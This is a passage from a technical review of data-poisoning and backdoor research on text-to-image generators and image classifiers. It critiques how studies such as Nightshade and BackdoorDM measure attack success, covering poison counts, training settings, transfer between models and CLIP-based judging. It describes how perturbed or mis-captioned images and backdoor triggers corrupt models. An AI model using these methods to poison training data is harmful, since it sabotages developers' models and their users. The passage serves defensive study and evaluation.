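The simplest useful experiment would vary the number of clean pairs for the targeted concept in the update. For example, it could keep 100 poisons in a corpus of 100,000 pairs and include 80, 800 or 8,000 clean pictures of dogs. If success depends on the absolute number of poisons, the attack should work about equally often each time, but if it depends on their share of the dog pictures, the attack should weaken steadily as clean ones are added. The experiment needs only the kind of continued training these studies already use, and it would also show developers how much correct data protects a concept.

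Testing the role of the checkpoint's history takes more work, because the experimenter has to control the original training. The ImageNet model that Ding and colleagues built shows a way to do this. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so one could train checkpoints with 50, 300 or all 1,200 images of collies and give each the same poisoned update. If the poison worked about equally well on all three, earlier clean data would offer little protection against a later poisoned update. If it worked much better on the checkpoints trained with fewer collies, existing experiments on well-trained checkpoints would understate how easily rare concepts can be poisoned.

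The effect of training order could be tested by training two models from random weights on identical data, with the poisons spread evenly through one run and concentrated near the end of the other. If later training overwrites earlier training, the late poisons should be far stronger. If both models fail equally often, continued training is a much better stand-in for training from scratch than the arithmetic above suggests.

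One could test whether the old concept is still in the weights by borrowing the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues and training a poisoned model on clean pictures that exclude the concept. If the model generates dogs again without training on any new dog pictures, the poison had only suppressed them. The 200,000-pair test can't settle this because its random sample would have included some pictures of the concept.

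### When the whole model fails

Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a generator's pictures for unrelated prompts, which Ding and colleagues call model implosion. The small number of poisons per concept is especially misleading here, because attacking 250 concepts with 100 poisons each takes 25,000 poisoned samples. Those samples make up 20% of the corpus when added to 100,000 clean pairs, and 33% when added to 50,000. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed 20%, and Nightshade was supposed to need far less.

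In the 500-concept experiment by Ding and colleagues, the poisoned fraction was 40%. Their theory ties the damage to this fraction and not to the count, through a measure called alignment difficulty, whose main part is the feature AD described earlier. With a mismatch of 0 for a clean pair and 1 for a poisoned pair, as in their proof, that part contributes

$$\frac{\alpha \, m \, C_P}{N}$$

where $m$ is the number of poisons per concept, $C_P$ the number of poisoned concepts, $N$ the size of the corpus and $\alpha$ a weight that they set at 0.8. For 20,000 poisons in 50,000 pairs, the term is 0.32. For the same 20,000 poisons in a corpus of 600 million, it is about 0.00003.

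If collapse depends on the fraction of poison images in the training data, reaching 20% of a web-scale corpus would take 150 million poison images on top of 600 million clean pairs. The 2% rule gives a lower estimate, about 4.9 million for 250 average concepts. No experiment shows which estimate is closer, but both are far above 25,000.

The number of poisoned concepts also seems to matter, along with the fraction of poisons in the update. When poisons made up 8% of the LAION update and covered 100 concepts, the share of matching pictures for unpoisoned concepts fell from 90% to 66%. In the ImageNet experiment, poisons made up 10% of the update but covered only ten classes, and accuracy on the other classes fell only from 73.5% to 72.4%. Ding and colleagues judged the two experiments with different classifiers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast supports their view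 that contradicting many concepts at once does more general damage than contradicting a few heavily.

Ding and colleagues also ran the many-concept attack on a model trained from scratch. The table gives the percentage of pictures that matched their prompts, then the percentage that both matched and passed the aesthetics test, which they call utility.

| Starting point | Matched, no poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts | Utility, from no poison to 500 concepts |
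|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 88% to 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91% | 85% | 81% | 72% | 89% to 12% |
| SDXL | 88% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 88% to 38% |
| Random weights | 76% | 64% | 54% | 52% | 73% to 48% |

The from-scratch model looks more robust than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its share of matching pictures fell 24 percentage points to 52%, while the checkpoint's fell 54 points to 36%. The from-scratch model's weaker start explains some of this difference, since it already failed a quarter of the time and had fewer matching pictures to lose. But a weaker start can't by itself explain why it also finished with a higher share.

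The difference cannot all be attributed to the starting point. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also began from a checkpoint and lost only 20 points on the matching test, although many of its pictures had become blocks of a single color. The models that started from checkpoints differ from one another about as much as they differ from the from-scratch model. The from-scratch model scored best of the four on utility, which is consistent with continued training exaggerating the damage, but one small and rather poor model is weak evidence.

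The interpretation of this result also depends on the paper's uncertain poison count. If each concept had 120 poisons, as the paper's other numbers imply, the from-scratch model had three times as many poisons as the continued model but the same poisoned fraction. Its smaller loss would then be hard to reconcile with the view that only the count matters. If each concept had 40, a much smaller fraction of the from-scratch corpus was poisoned, and the model's better result would be unsurprising.

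### A similar distortion in privacy research

Researchers have checked how fine-tuning affects the apparent strength of another kind of attack, membership inference. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether an image was in a model's training data, usually by testing whether the model removes noise from it unusually well. Some researchers had evaluated such attacks on Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning it on a small dataset, so that they would know exactly which images it had trained on.

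In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (WACV 2024), Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues compared attacks on a fine-tuned model with attacks on the original. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 633 Pokémon pictures. To test the original model, they built a new dataset from LAION, making the images from inside and outside the training data as alike as they could. They set each attack to wrongly flag 1% of the outside images, a threshold at which random guessing would identify 1% of the training images. The best attack on the fine-tuned model identified 99.5% of its training images. The same attack identified 2.42% on the original model, where no attack did better than 2.51%.

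In later work, Liang and You (2024) also found that the performance of membership inference attacks dropped sharply on pretrained models with fairer test data (*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*). In *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025), the standard attacks "completely failed" on pretrained Stable Diffusion.

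The training settings in that last paper may explain this. One of its models was fine-tuned on 416 Pokémon pictures for 15,000 updates of one image each, so it trained on each picture about 36 times. Two others trained on each picture 60 times. A model trained that often on a few hundred images will start to memorize them, and membership attacks detect that memorization.

Poisoning studies also use a small corpus and introduce the data under test late, so some inflation is likely when their results are used to estimate the effect of poison in training from scratch. The amount may differ from that in membership inference, which depends on traces of individual pictures. A poison teaches an association that many pictures share, and generators routinely learn such associations from web-scale data. Privacy researchers could also run their attacks on the original Stable Diffusion because the images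 they were looking for were already in its training data, whereas poisoning researchers can't add poison to a finished training run. Poisoning studies can at least report how many times the model trained on each poisoned pair, since 100 poisons repeated 30 times may have a very different effect from 100 poisons used once.

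## How much do training settings, attacker knowledge and repetition change the result?

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers were poisoning image classifiers, programs that label pictures, for years before they turned to text-to-image generators. They tested each new attack in its own set-up, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest or how well any would work elsewhere. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt four published attacks in a single framework, then changed one feature of each set-up at a time.

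Two of the four were feature collision, from 2018, and convex polytope, from 2019. Feature collision alters pictures of, say, frogs until the classifier's internal description of them (their features) nearly matches its description of one particular airplane picture. A classifier trained on these pictures should then label that airplane a frog. Convex polytope surrounds the airplane's features with those of several altered pictures instead of trying to match them. A trial succeeds if the classifier gives the target picture the wrong label the attacker chose.

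The inventors of these attacks had run 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained models and mostly with one pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100, and for each trial they randomly chose one of ten trained models, the target picture, the class to poison and the pictures to alter.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, rebuilt | 92% | 88% |
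| With normalization, random crops and flips, Adam optimizer | 42% | 37% |
| The same with the SGD optimizer | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| ResNet-18, a widely used network, as the victim | 4% | 88% (as in the original) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning on different datasets | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
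| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

(The paper gives 19% in its main text and 12% in an appendix for convex polytope with SGD.)

Adam and SGD are two rules for updating a model's weights based on the loss. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. The convex polytope attack did get much weaker when SGD replaced Adam, but the feature collision attack did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Feature collision's entire drop in effectiveness came from the normalization, crops and flips, which nearly every developer uses.

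No single correction derived from this table would suit every new attack, because the same change can ruin one attack and help another. Even dataset size had no consistent effect. With the poisoned fraction held at 1%, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures cut convex polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% but raised the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92%.

The benchmark that came out of this work includes a later attack, Bullseye Polytope. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact feature extractor and the developer trained only a final layer on top. When the developer trained the whole classifier from scratch, it succeeded 2.33% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacker controlled a larger share of the class in the TinyImageNet test.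 A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures and a TinyImageNet class has 500, so the 500 poisons used on CIFAR-10 made up a tenth of their class, while the 250 used on TinyImageNet made up half. The TinyImageNet figure is based on only 25 trials and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Why generators may behave differently

The older classifier attacks rely on features that barely change during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew* that these attacks were designed for fine-tuning, where the feature extractor is nearly fixed. A classifier trained from scratch develops new features as it trains, so a frog image altered to match an airplane in one set of features may look like an ordinary frog in another.

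Stable Diffusion doesn't have this protection. Its image encoder stays frozen, so a perturbed picture produces the same misleading latent throughout training. That probably explains why Nightshade worked on a model trained from scratch when feature collision mostly failed in that setting. The goals also differ, since a classifier attack of this kind has to move one particular picture across a decision boundary, whereas a generator attack teaches a broad association that every poisoned image reinforces.

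Cropping and resizing could still affect results for perturbed images. Shan and colleagues cropped their pictures to 512 by 512 pixels before altering them. A developer who crops or resizes them again will feed the encoder slightly different pixels, and none of the paper's defense experiments covers this. Poisoning with mismatched captions should be much less sensitive to these changes, because a partly cropped subject is usually still recognizable.

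An attack may also do worse under new settings only because the attacker hadn't prepared for them. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Geiping and colleagues, random crops and flips during the developer's training cut the attack's success from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker simulated the same crops and flips while making the poisons, success returned to 91.25%. So a benchmark that keeps an attack fixed while changing the training settings can make it look weaker than it would be if the attacker had prepared for those settings.

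### Training settings in the text-to-image studies

Shan and colleagues give no learning rate, batch size or number of passes over the data for continued training, which produced the headline figure. Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00004, following Nightshade. The two teams overlap almost entirely, so Shan and colleagues probably used the same rate.

The settings matter because they determine how far each poison moves the weights. In its simplest form, one update is

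$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for pair $i$. A higher learning rate makes every poison count for more and also erodes the checkpoint's earlier knowledge faster. If it is too high, the model starts to produce broken pictures for every prompt, and a success rate that counts any failure to draw a dog will credit those to the attack.

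The number of updates determines how often the model trains on each poison. With $n$ poisons in a corpus of $N$ pairs, $S$ updates expose the model to poison about

$$E = \frac{nSB}{N}$$

times in total. Take 100 poisons in a corpus of 100,000 pairs, with 64 pairs per batch. After 1,000 updates the model has trained on a poisoned pair 64 times, and many of the poisons haven't been used at all. After 20,000 updates the total is 1,280, with the same poison count.

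Batch size has a subtler effect. In a batch of 64, a poison shares its update with 63 other pairs, nearly all about something else. If the learning rate and number of passes stay the same, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, and each poison moves the weights less. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which largely offsets this.

Which parts of the model are frozen during training could make poisoning more or less effective. If a developer also trains the text encoder, the poison can shift the vector for "dog" as well. Retraining the image encoder might weaken perturbed images, because their latents would no longer match the attacker's calculations. A company that trains only a small add-on, such as a LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and can remove the poison by removing the add-on.

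Shan and colleagues report no experiment that varies the learning rate, the batch size or the number of passes over the training data. Testing three learning rates at three training lengths on one checkpoint would take nine runs per concept, and would show whether the attack still works with fewer than 100 poison samples when those settings change.

### Is there a clean-trained control?

Shan and colleagues report that their four clean models drew the wrong thing less than 8% of the time. The clean version of the model trained from scratch is a proper control because it went through the same training without poison. For the other three, the paper doesn't say whether "clean" means the original checkpoint or a copy trained further on clean pairs, but elsewhere it describes the clean version as the pretrained model before any update, which suggests the original checkpoint.

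This gap matters little for the main result, because the paper contains another comparison that serves much the same purpose. After poisoning one concept in SDXL, Shan and colleagues also tested an average of 1,929 distant concepts on the same model. The failure rate for these was 5% with 100 or 200 poisons and 6% with 300. The continued training left unrelated words about as reliable as before, so nearly all of the failure on the poisoned word must come from the poison.

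The missing control matters more when many concepts are poisoned at once, because no part of the model is left untouched for comparison. With 100 poisoned concepts, SDXL's Fréchet inception distance rose from 15.0 to 28.5. Some of that rise could come from continued training on random web pictures of lower quality than the model's own training data. Ding and colleagues did train clean copies, and their results clearly show that poison causes most of this kind of damage, but not how much of the rise in SDXL's score is due to poison.

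### What the attacker needs to know

In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a clean copy of the model under attack. They then dropped this assumption and tested poisons made with one model against another. The table gives the success rates with 200 perturbed images, as measured by the CLIP classifier. LD-CC is the model they trained from scratch.

| Attacker's model | LD-CC | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
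|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

When attacker and trainer used the same model, the attack succeeded 87–96% of the time. When they used different models, the success rate averaged 83% across the twelve pairings, with a low of 72%. The drop was far larger in the classifier experiments, where feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the attacker didn't know the architecture. Attacks made with SDXL were almost as successful against other models as against SDXL itself. Shan and colleagues suggest this may be because a better model extracts more general features.

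The loss in transfer may be larger than it looks, because the attack is near its ceiling with 200 poisons. Even a substantial loss of strength per poison would lower the success rate by only a few points. The headline figure is for fewer than 100 poisons, and the paper has no transfer results at that level.

The models are also closely related. Stability AI released the three pretrained ones, and LD-CC uses the design that Stable Diffusion is based on. According to Ding and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 has the same image encoder as version 1, while SDXL has a retrained encoder of the same architecture. A perturbation that fools one of these encoders has a good chance of fooling the others. The table is therefore good evidence about transfer within this family but weak evidence about transfer to a generator whose developer built its encoder independently.

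DeepFloyd might settle the matter because it generates pixels directly and has no latent encoder of this kind, but its results are hard to interpret. Shan and colleagues don't explain which part of DeepFloyd they used to make poisons, or why poisons made for Stable Diffusion's encoder should work on it. A perturbed image of a dog still looks like a dog at the pixel level, so success rates of 79–90% against DeepFloyd are surprising enough to deserve replication.

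An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still use mismatched captions. This method doesn't depend on any encoder, but it needs more poisoned samples and is easier to filter out.

### How many trained models are behind each percentage?

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers, and had it train five models on the same data. All five models ranked the attacker's label among their top five answers for the target picture, but only one ranked it first. If they had trained a single model, they would have measured a top-answer success rate of either 0% or 100%.

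One CIFAR-10 study calls poisoning "volatile" because some pairs of classes and some target pictures are easier to attack than others, and because training is random. The initial weights, the order of the data and the random crops all vary, so the same poisoned dataset may work one time and fail the next. To account for this, the researchers drew ten random attack cases, made one poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight new models on every dataset. They averaged the eight results within each case and computed the standard error from the ten averages.

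The last step makes a large difference. In the experiment where crops and flips cut success to 32.5%, they report a standard error of 12.3 points. Treating the 80 trained models as independent would have given

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{80}} \approx 0.052$$

or 5.2 points. The correct figure is more than twice as large because models trained on the same case tend to succeed or fail together. For estimating the average, those 80 models were worth about 15 independent ones.

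The same problem is worse for poisoned generators. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per poisoned model, but all the images from one model come from the same weights, and so from the same poisons, clean pairs and training order. They don't measure how much the result would vary if the model were retrained with different ones.

With $R$ independently trained models and $m$ pictures from each, the standard error of the average success rate is

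$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{w}{Rm}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true success rate from one trained model to the next and $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ within a model whose own success rate is $p$. Generating more pictures shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 80% and trained models vary around it by 10 points. One model with 1,000 pictures then gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Ten models with 100 pictures each give 3.4 points for the same number of pictures, though at ten times the training cost.

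Nobody has published a value of $\sigma$ for Nightshade, and Shan and colleagues don't state how many models they trained for each result. The value may well be smaller than for classifiers, because a generator's picture of a dog doesn't depend on one borderline case. The paper does contain a hint of its size. For SDXL with 200 poisons, the success rate is 91% in the transfer results and 96% in the results on related concepts. If both figures average over all 121 concepts, random variation among the pictures would explain a difference of about a tenth of a point. The rest must come from differences in the concepts, poisons or training runs, or from a change in method.

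If the researchers trained one model per concept, their averages are better founded than this discussion might suggest, since 121 concepts would mean 121 training runs. The right confidence interval is then easy to compute. Take the success rate for each concept, averaged over its runs if there are several, and treat those rates as the data:

$$\bar{p} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{C}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $\bar{p}$ is their average success rate, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rates, and $t$ is the usual multiplier for $C-1$ degrees of freedom. With 121 concepts and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the average. With five concepts and the same standard deviation, it extends 25 points either side, however many pictures each model generates.

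This interval applies only to concepts chosen the same way as those in the sample. It also can't separate hard concepts from unlucky training runs; doing so would take at least two runs for some of the concepts. If every run uses the same checkpoint and clean pairs, the interval doesn't measure how much the result would change with another corpus.

Comparing two attacks takes less data if both face the same cases. Geiping and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each method had the same targets and poison classes. They also tuned their CIFAR-10 attack on different cases from the ones they reported. Researchers could likewise tune a text-to-image attack on one list of concepts and measure it on another.

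### Diffusion attacks under common settings

The closest counterpart to the classifier benchmark is *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which re-ran nine backdoor attacks, which need a trigger, on diffusion models. Five of the attacks or variants were meant to make Stable Diffusion draw a cat when a prompt with the trigger asked for a dog. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, found a cat.

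| Attack | What the attacker changes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Text encoder | 96.8% | 83.7% |
| PaaS, textual inversion | The vector for one new word | 88.7% | 67.7% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights, edited directly | 61.1% | 52.6% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | Weights of the generator | 51.3% | 4.4% |
| BadT2I | Denoising network, with an altered loss | 40.3% | 8.3% |

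Every attack got weaker on the newer model, but by very different amounts, and the two lowest-ranked attacks swapped places. The 67.7% for textual inversion may be a copying error, since an unrelated attack in the same results matches its scores on two measures. The ranking also depends on what counts as success. RickRolling produced the most cats but kept only 5.5% of the other things the prompts asked for, such as a beach or a sofa, while EvilEdit kept 85%.

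The common framework didn't make the training settings comparable. Textual inversion, which adjusts a single word vector, and DreamBooth, which adjusts the model's weights, both ran at a learning rate of 0.0005. Lin and colleagues attribute DreamBooth's weaker results to the fact that it changes more of the model. A learning rate too high for DreamBooth would explain those results equally well. It would also fit the damage to ordinary prompts, where DreamBooth's accuracy was 71% and the other four scored 83–84%.

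Even settings that apply after training can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On small CIFAR-10 generators that take no text, the BadDiffusion attack reproduced its target picture with an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for TrojDiff. When Lin and colleagues switched to a faster procedure for removing the noise, BadDiffusion's error rose to 0.36 and TrojDiff's stayed at 0.07. These attacks hide their trigger in the starting noise, so they are unusually sensitive to that procedure, and Nightshade should be less so.

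Only one of the nine attacks, BiBadDiff, resembles the poisoning that someone could do by posting pictures on the web, because it only adds wrongly captioned images and doesn't alter the training process. Its target patch appeared in only 34% of the pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest that its inventors tested it with simple prompts on a small classification dataset, and that it is less effective with realistic descriptions. But the poisoned model also satisfied only 19% of the checks on ordinary prompts without a trigger, so the training may have gone wrong. The benchmark has no copy of the model trained on clean data for comparison, and its lists of training settings omit BiBadDiff.

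*BackdoorDM* shows that the success rates and rankings of attacks on diffusion models change with the model and the settings, as they did for classifiers. However, the benchmark leaves out Nightshade, tests every object attack with the same substitution of a cat for a dog, and reports no error bars. The closest thing to a re-run of Nightshade is its use as a baseline in *Customization under Fire*, which presents a rival attack designed for LoRA add-ons.

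## Do CLIP scores and human judges agree on when an attack succeeded?

The success rates in the earlier sections count pictures that don't show what the prompt asked for, and a program built on CLIP usually did the counting. CLIP and people mostly agree when a poisoned model draws a clear cat in place of a dog, but they agree much less when the picture is malformed or blank. One common CLIP test can rate a badly damaged model as nearly intact.

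### Two tests built on CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which turn a picture $x$ and a text $y$ into vectors of equal length. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

In theory the score runs from −1 to 1. In practice nearly all pictures and captions fall in a narrow band, roughly from 0.2 for a meaningless picture to a little over 0.3 for a good match. (Some papers multiply the cosine by 2.5, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing numbers.)

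To count successes with the CLIP score, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which a picture counts as showing the concept. A CLIP classifier needs no cut-off, because it only compares the scores for the labels on its list. If $y_k$ is the caption for label $k$, the classifier's choice is

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \text{sim}(x, y_k)$$

The two tests can disagree about the same picture. The table uses made-up scores and a cut-off of 0.24 for two pictures that a model generated from a prompt for a dog.

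| Picture | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | CLIP score test | CLIP classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with features of both | 0.26 | 0.28 | Dog | Cat |
| Small, blurred dog | 0.22 | 0.19 | Not a dog | Dog |

By the CLIP score test, the attack failed on the hybrid animal and succeeded on the blurred dog. The classifier gives the reverse result.

### What Nightshade counted as a success

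Shan and colleagues used a CLIP classifier that chose from 91 object labels or 30 style labels, and they counted any label other than the requested one as a success for the attacker.

An attack counts as successful whenever the image's label doesn't match the request, which is an easy standard to meet. If a broken model ignored its prompts, its labels would match the request for an average of one object in 91, whatever it drew. Its attack success rate would be 98.9% for objects and, by the same reasoning, 96.7% for styles. A high rate therefore doesn't distinguish a model that draws cats instead of dogs from one that draws static. Nightshade's SDXL model wasn't broken in this way, because it still drew unrelated concepts reliably. But the rate for "dog" doesn't separate failures that were cats from those that were malformed dogs.

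Some of the labels also overlap. The paper's list of objects includes "person", "lawyer" and "astronaut", as well as both "desk" and "table". Its styles include Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism. If the classifier labels an accurate picture of a lawyer "person", the attack counts as a success.

The clean models' error rate of under 8% limits how often this can happen. To remove these errors from a measured success rate $r$, let $e$ be the clean model's error rate. The share of otherwise correct pictures that the poison spoiled is then

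$$a = \frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

With $e$ at 8%, the correction lowers a measured rate of 77% to 75%, and 92% to 91%. It barely affects strong attacks, but it would lower a measured rate of 20% to 13%.

It would be better to correct each concept separately. If the 8% is an average over all 121 concepts, nine of them could fail every time on a clean model without the average exceeding 8%. The classifier's measured attack success rate for those nine would be 100% even without any poisoning.

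### Choosing a cut-off for the CLIP score

Ding and colleagues applied a cut-off to the CLIP score, though they acknowledge that there is "no known threshold" for accuracy. They set the cut-off at 0.236, the score that 10% of pictures generated with a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell below. They also looked through pictures by hand and judged the cut-off to be fair.

The clean model's 90% accuracy therefore results from the choice of cut-off and doesn't mean that one in ten of its pictures was wrong. The figure is useful only as a baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy.

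Small changes to the cut-off matter because the clean scores are tightly packed, with a mean of 0.273 and a standard deviation of 0.0276. If the scores are normally distributed, 16% of the clean pictures would fail with a cut-off 0.01 higher, and 4% would fail with one 0.01 lower. For a damaged model whose scores cluster around the cut-off, a shift of 0.01 could change the reported accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

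*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) offers a rough outside check on the cut-off of 0.236. People and CLIP both matched pictures with one of four possible utterances, and the results supported a threshold of about 0.24 to 0.26 for a close match. The cut-off is just below this range, so it seems reasonable. But the range is wide for this purpose, because on the same normal approximation a cut-off of 0.24 would fail 12% of Ding and colleagues' clean pictures and one of 0.26 would fail 32%.

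Researchers also can't simply apply one study's cut-off in another. Shan and colleagues report the average CLIP scores of several models for 20,000 prompts taken from captions in the COCO image collection.

| Model | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 |
| SDXL with 100 poisoned concepts | 0.27 |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | 0.26 |
| SDXL with 250 poisoned concepts | 0.24 |
| SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts | 0.21 |
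| Random noise | 0.20 |

In Shan and colleagues' study, the CLIP scores of random noise and what was then a leading generator differ by only 0.13. Shan and colleagues describe the model that averaged 0.24 as close to one that outputs noise, but Ding and colleagues would count a single picture with that score as accurate. The two papers' scores are evidently not on the same scale. Ding and colleagues' clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged only 0.273, and their clean SDXL passed the cut-off slightly less often than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, so better pictures alone can't explain the 0.33 that Shan and colleagues report for SDXL. The longer COCO captions may explain the difference, or the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP.

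### High scores for blank pictures

The CLIP score's worst failure in this literature was on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 100 concepts poisoned, 85.4% of the model's pictures still scored above the CLIP cut-off. But the share that passed a visual quality test fell from 95.0% to 28.8%, and many of the pictures were single blocks of color.

Only 18.1% of the pictures passed both tests. Another 67% had a CLIP score high enough to count as accurate but failed on quality, and these made up almost four fifths of the "accurate" pictures. Anyone who relied on the CLIP score alone would have concluded that the attack did little harm.

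A CLIP classifier would probably have led to the opposite conclusion. It would have had to give each block of color some label, which would rarely have been correct. Nearly all of these pictures would therefore have counted as successes for the attacker under Nightshade's rule.

The quality test is an aesthetics score, also built on CLIP, with a cut-off of 6.5. It detects blank pictures but not well-drawn pictures of the wrong thing, the usual result of poisoning a single concept. The utility measure detects both kinds of failure because a picture has to pass both tests, so Ding and colleagues were right to prefer it.

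CLIP scores can also diverge from human judgments outside poisoning research. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image generators, had models edit pictures in five successive steps. Human ratings of quality fell by an average of 44.2%, while the average CLIP score rose slightly.

### A trained classifier as the judge

For their ImageNet experiment, Ding and colleagues switched to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They were concerned that the CLIP-based measures, developed around LAION pictures, would be biased on ImageNet's smaller ones. ResNet-50 recognized the requested class in 1.3% of the pictures for poisoned classes when ten classes were poisoned, 0.2% with 50 and none with 100.

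In the LAION experiment with 100 concepts and mismatched captions, 64% of the pictures for poisoned concepts still passed the CLIP score test. The training data explains much of the difference between this result and the ImageNet one, since the poisoned ImageNet classes had no correct pictures in the update. The ImageNet experiment also used a different judge, ResNet-50, which assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels. Many of those labels are dog breeds, so a picture of a slightly wrong dog fails. Ding and colleagues say that this way of measuring accuracy amplifies the effect of the poison. They didn't run both judges on the same pictures, so it's unknown how much of the gap comes from each cause.

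The choice of judge might also help explain a puzzling result in the same paper. Ding and colleagues used Nightshade's released code to make 40 perturbed images for each of 100 concepts. After poisoning, only 19% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures for those concepts failed the CLIP score test, compared with 28% for concepts that nobody had poisoned. Shan and colleagues, however, reported 70–80% success with 50 such images.

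The attack may have been weaker in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model, poison count and number of concepts under attack. But the CLIP score would also understate a half-successful attack, because a picture that is partly a dog and partly a cat can pass a cut-off for "dog" and still get the label "cat". Running a CLIP classifier on their pictures would take little effort and show which explanation is right.

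### Nightshade's human study

Shan and colleagues recruited 185 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $15 an hour. Participants had to speak English, have completed at least 100 surveys, and have an approval rate above 99%. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen pictures and rated how accurately the prompt described each one, on a five-point scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". The researchers counted the two lowest ratings as a success for the attacker.

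For the model trained from scratch on mismatched captions, the attack success rate was higher when judged by people than when measured by CLIP. The rates were 82% and 77% with 500 poisons, and 98% and 92% with 1,000. For the pretrained checkpoints with 750 poisons, the two methods agreed.

The study's 3,700 human ratings can support averages across concepts but are too few to show much about any particular concept. Spread over 121 concepts and four models, they come to about 7.6 ratings for each combination, and those had to cover several poison counts and both kinds of poison. If the study tested five counts of each kind, which is plausible but not stated in the text, there would be fewer than one rating for each combination of concept, model, kind and count.

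Even the averages are imprecise. On the same assumption, each model had about 92 ratings at each count for each kind of poison. The margin of error around 82% is then about 8 points, so the 5-point difference from CLIP could be chance. The margin around 98% is only about 3 points, so the 6-point difference there is probably real. Shan and colleagues also say that people generally gave the attacks higher success rates than CLIP did, which is better evidence than either comparison alone.

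Participants also judged whether pictures were usable, and their answers suggest that CLIP misses a good deal of damage. Shan and colleagues asked people whether they could use pictures that had received the correct label, including one of a dog with six legs. People found 40% of these pictures usable with 25 poisons and only 20% with 50.

At 50 poisons, 20–30% of the pictures still had the right label. If a fifth of those were usable, only 4–6% of all pictures were both correct and usable, which makes the attack look considerably stronger than its 70–80% success rate suggests. But the paper gives no usability figure for a clean model, and generators of that period often drew strange hands and legs even without poisoning. Usability also measures a different kind of harm, because a six-legged dog is a success for an attacker who wants to make the model useless for drawing dogs but not for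 one who wants it to draw cats instead.

### Why people reject more pictures, and when they might reject fewer

The six-legged dog suggests a simple explanation for the gap. A CLIP classifier picks the label that fits best, and "dog" still fits a deformed dog better than the other labels do. A person who is asked how accurate the picture is can count the extra legs as an error.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose people's verdicts are correct and they reject a share $t$ of the pictures. The classifier gives a wrong label to a fraction $q$ of the pictures people reject and to a fraction $e$ of those they accept. Its measured success rate is then

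$$r = qt + e(1-t)$$

With $e$ at 8%, the first pair of results (82% and 77%) gives a $q$ of 0.92, and the second (98% and 92%) gives 0.94. Both gaps are therefore consistent with a classifier that misses 6–8% of the pictures people reject. Two data points can't prove this, but we would expect a steady miss rate if some fraction of poisoned pictures were deformed versions of the right thing.

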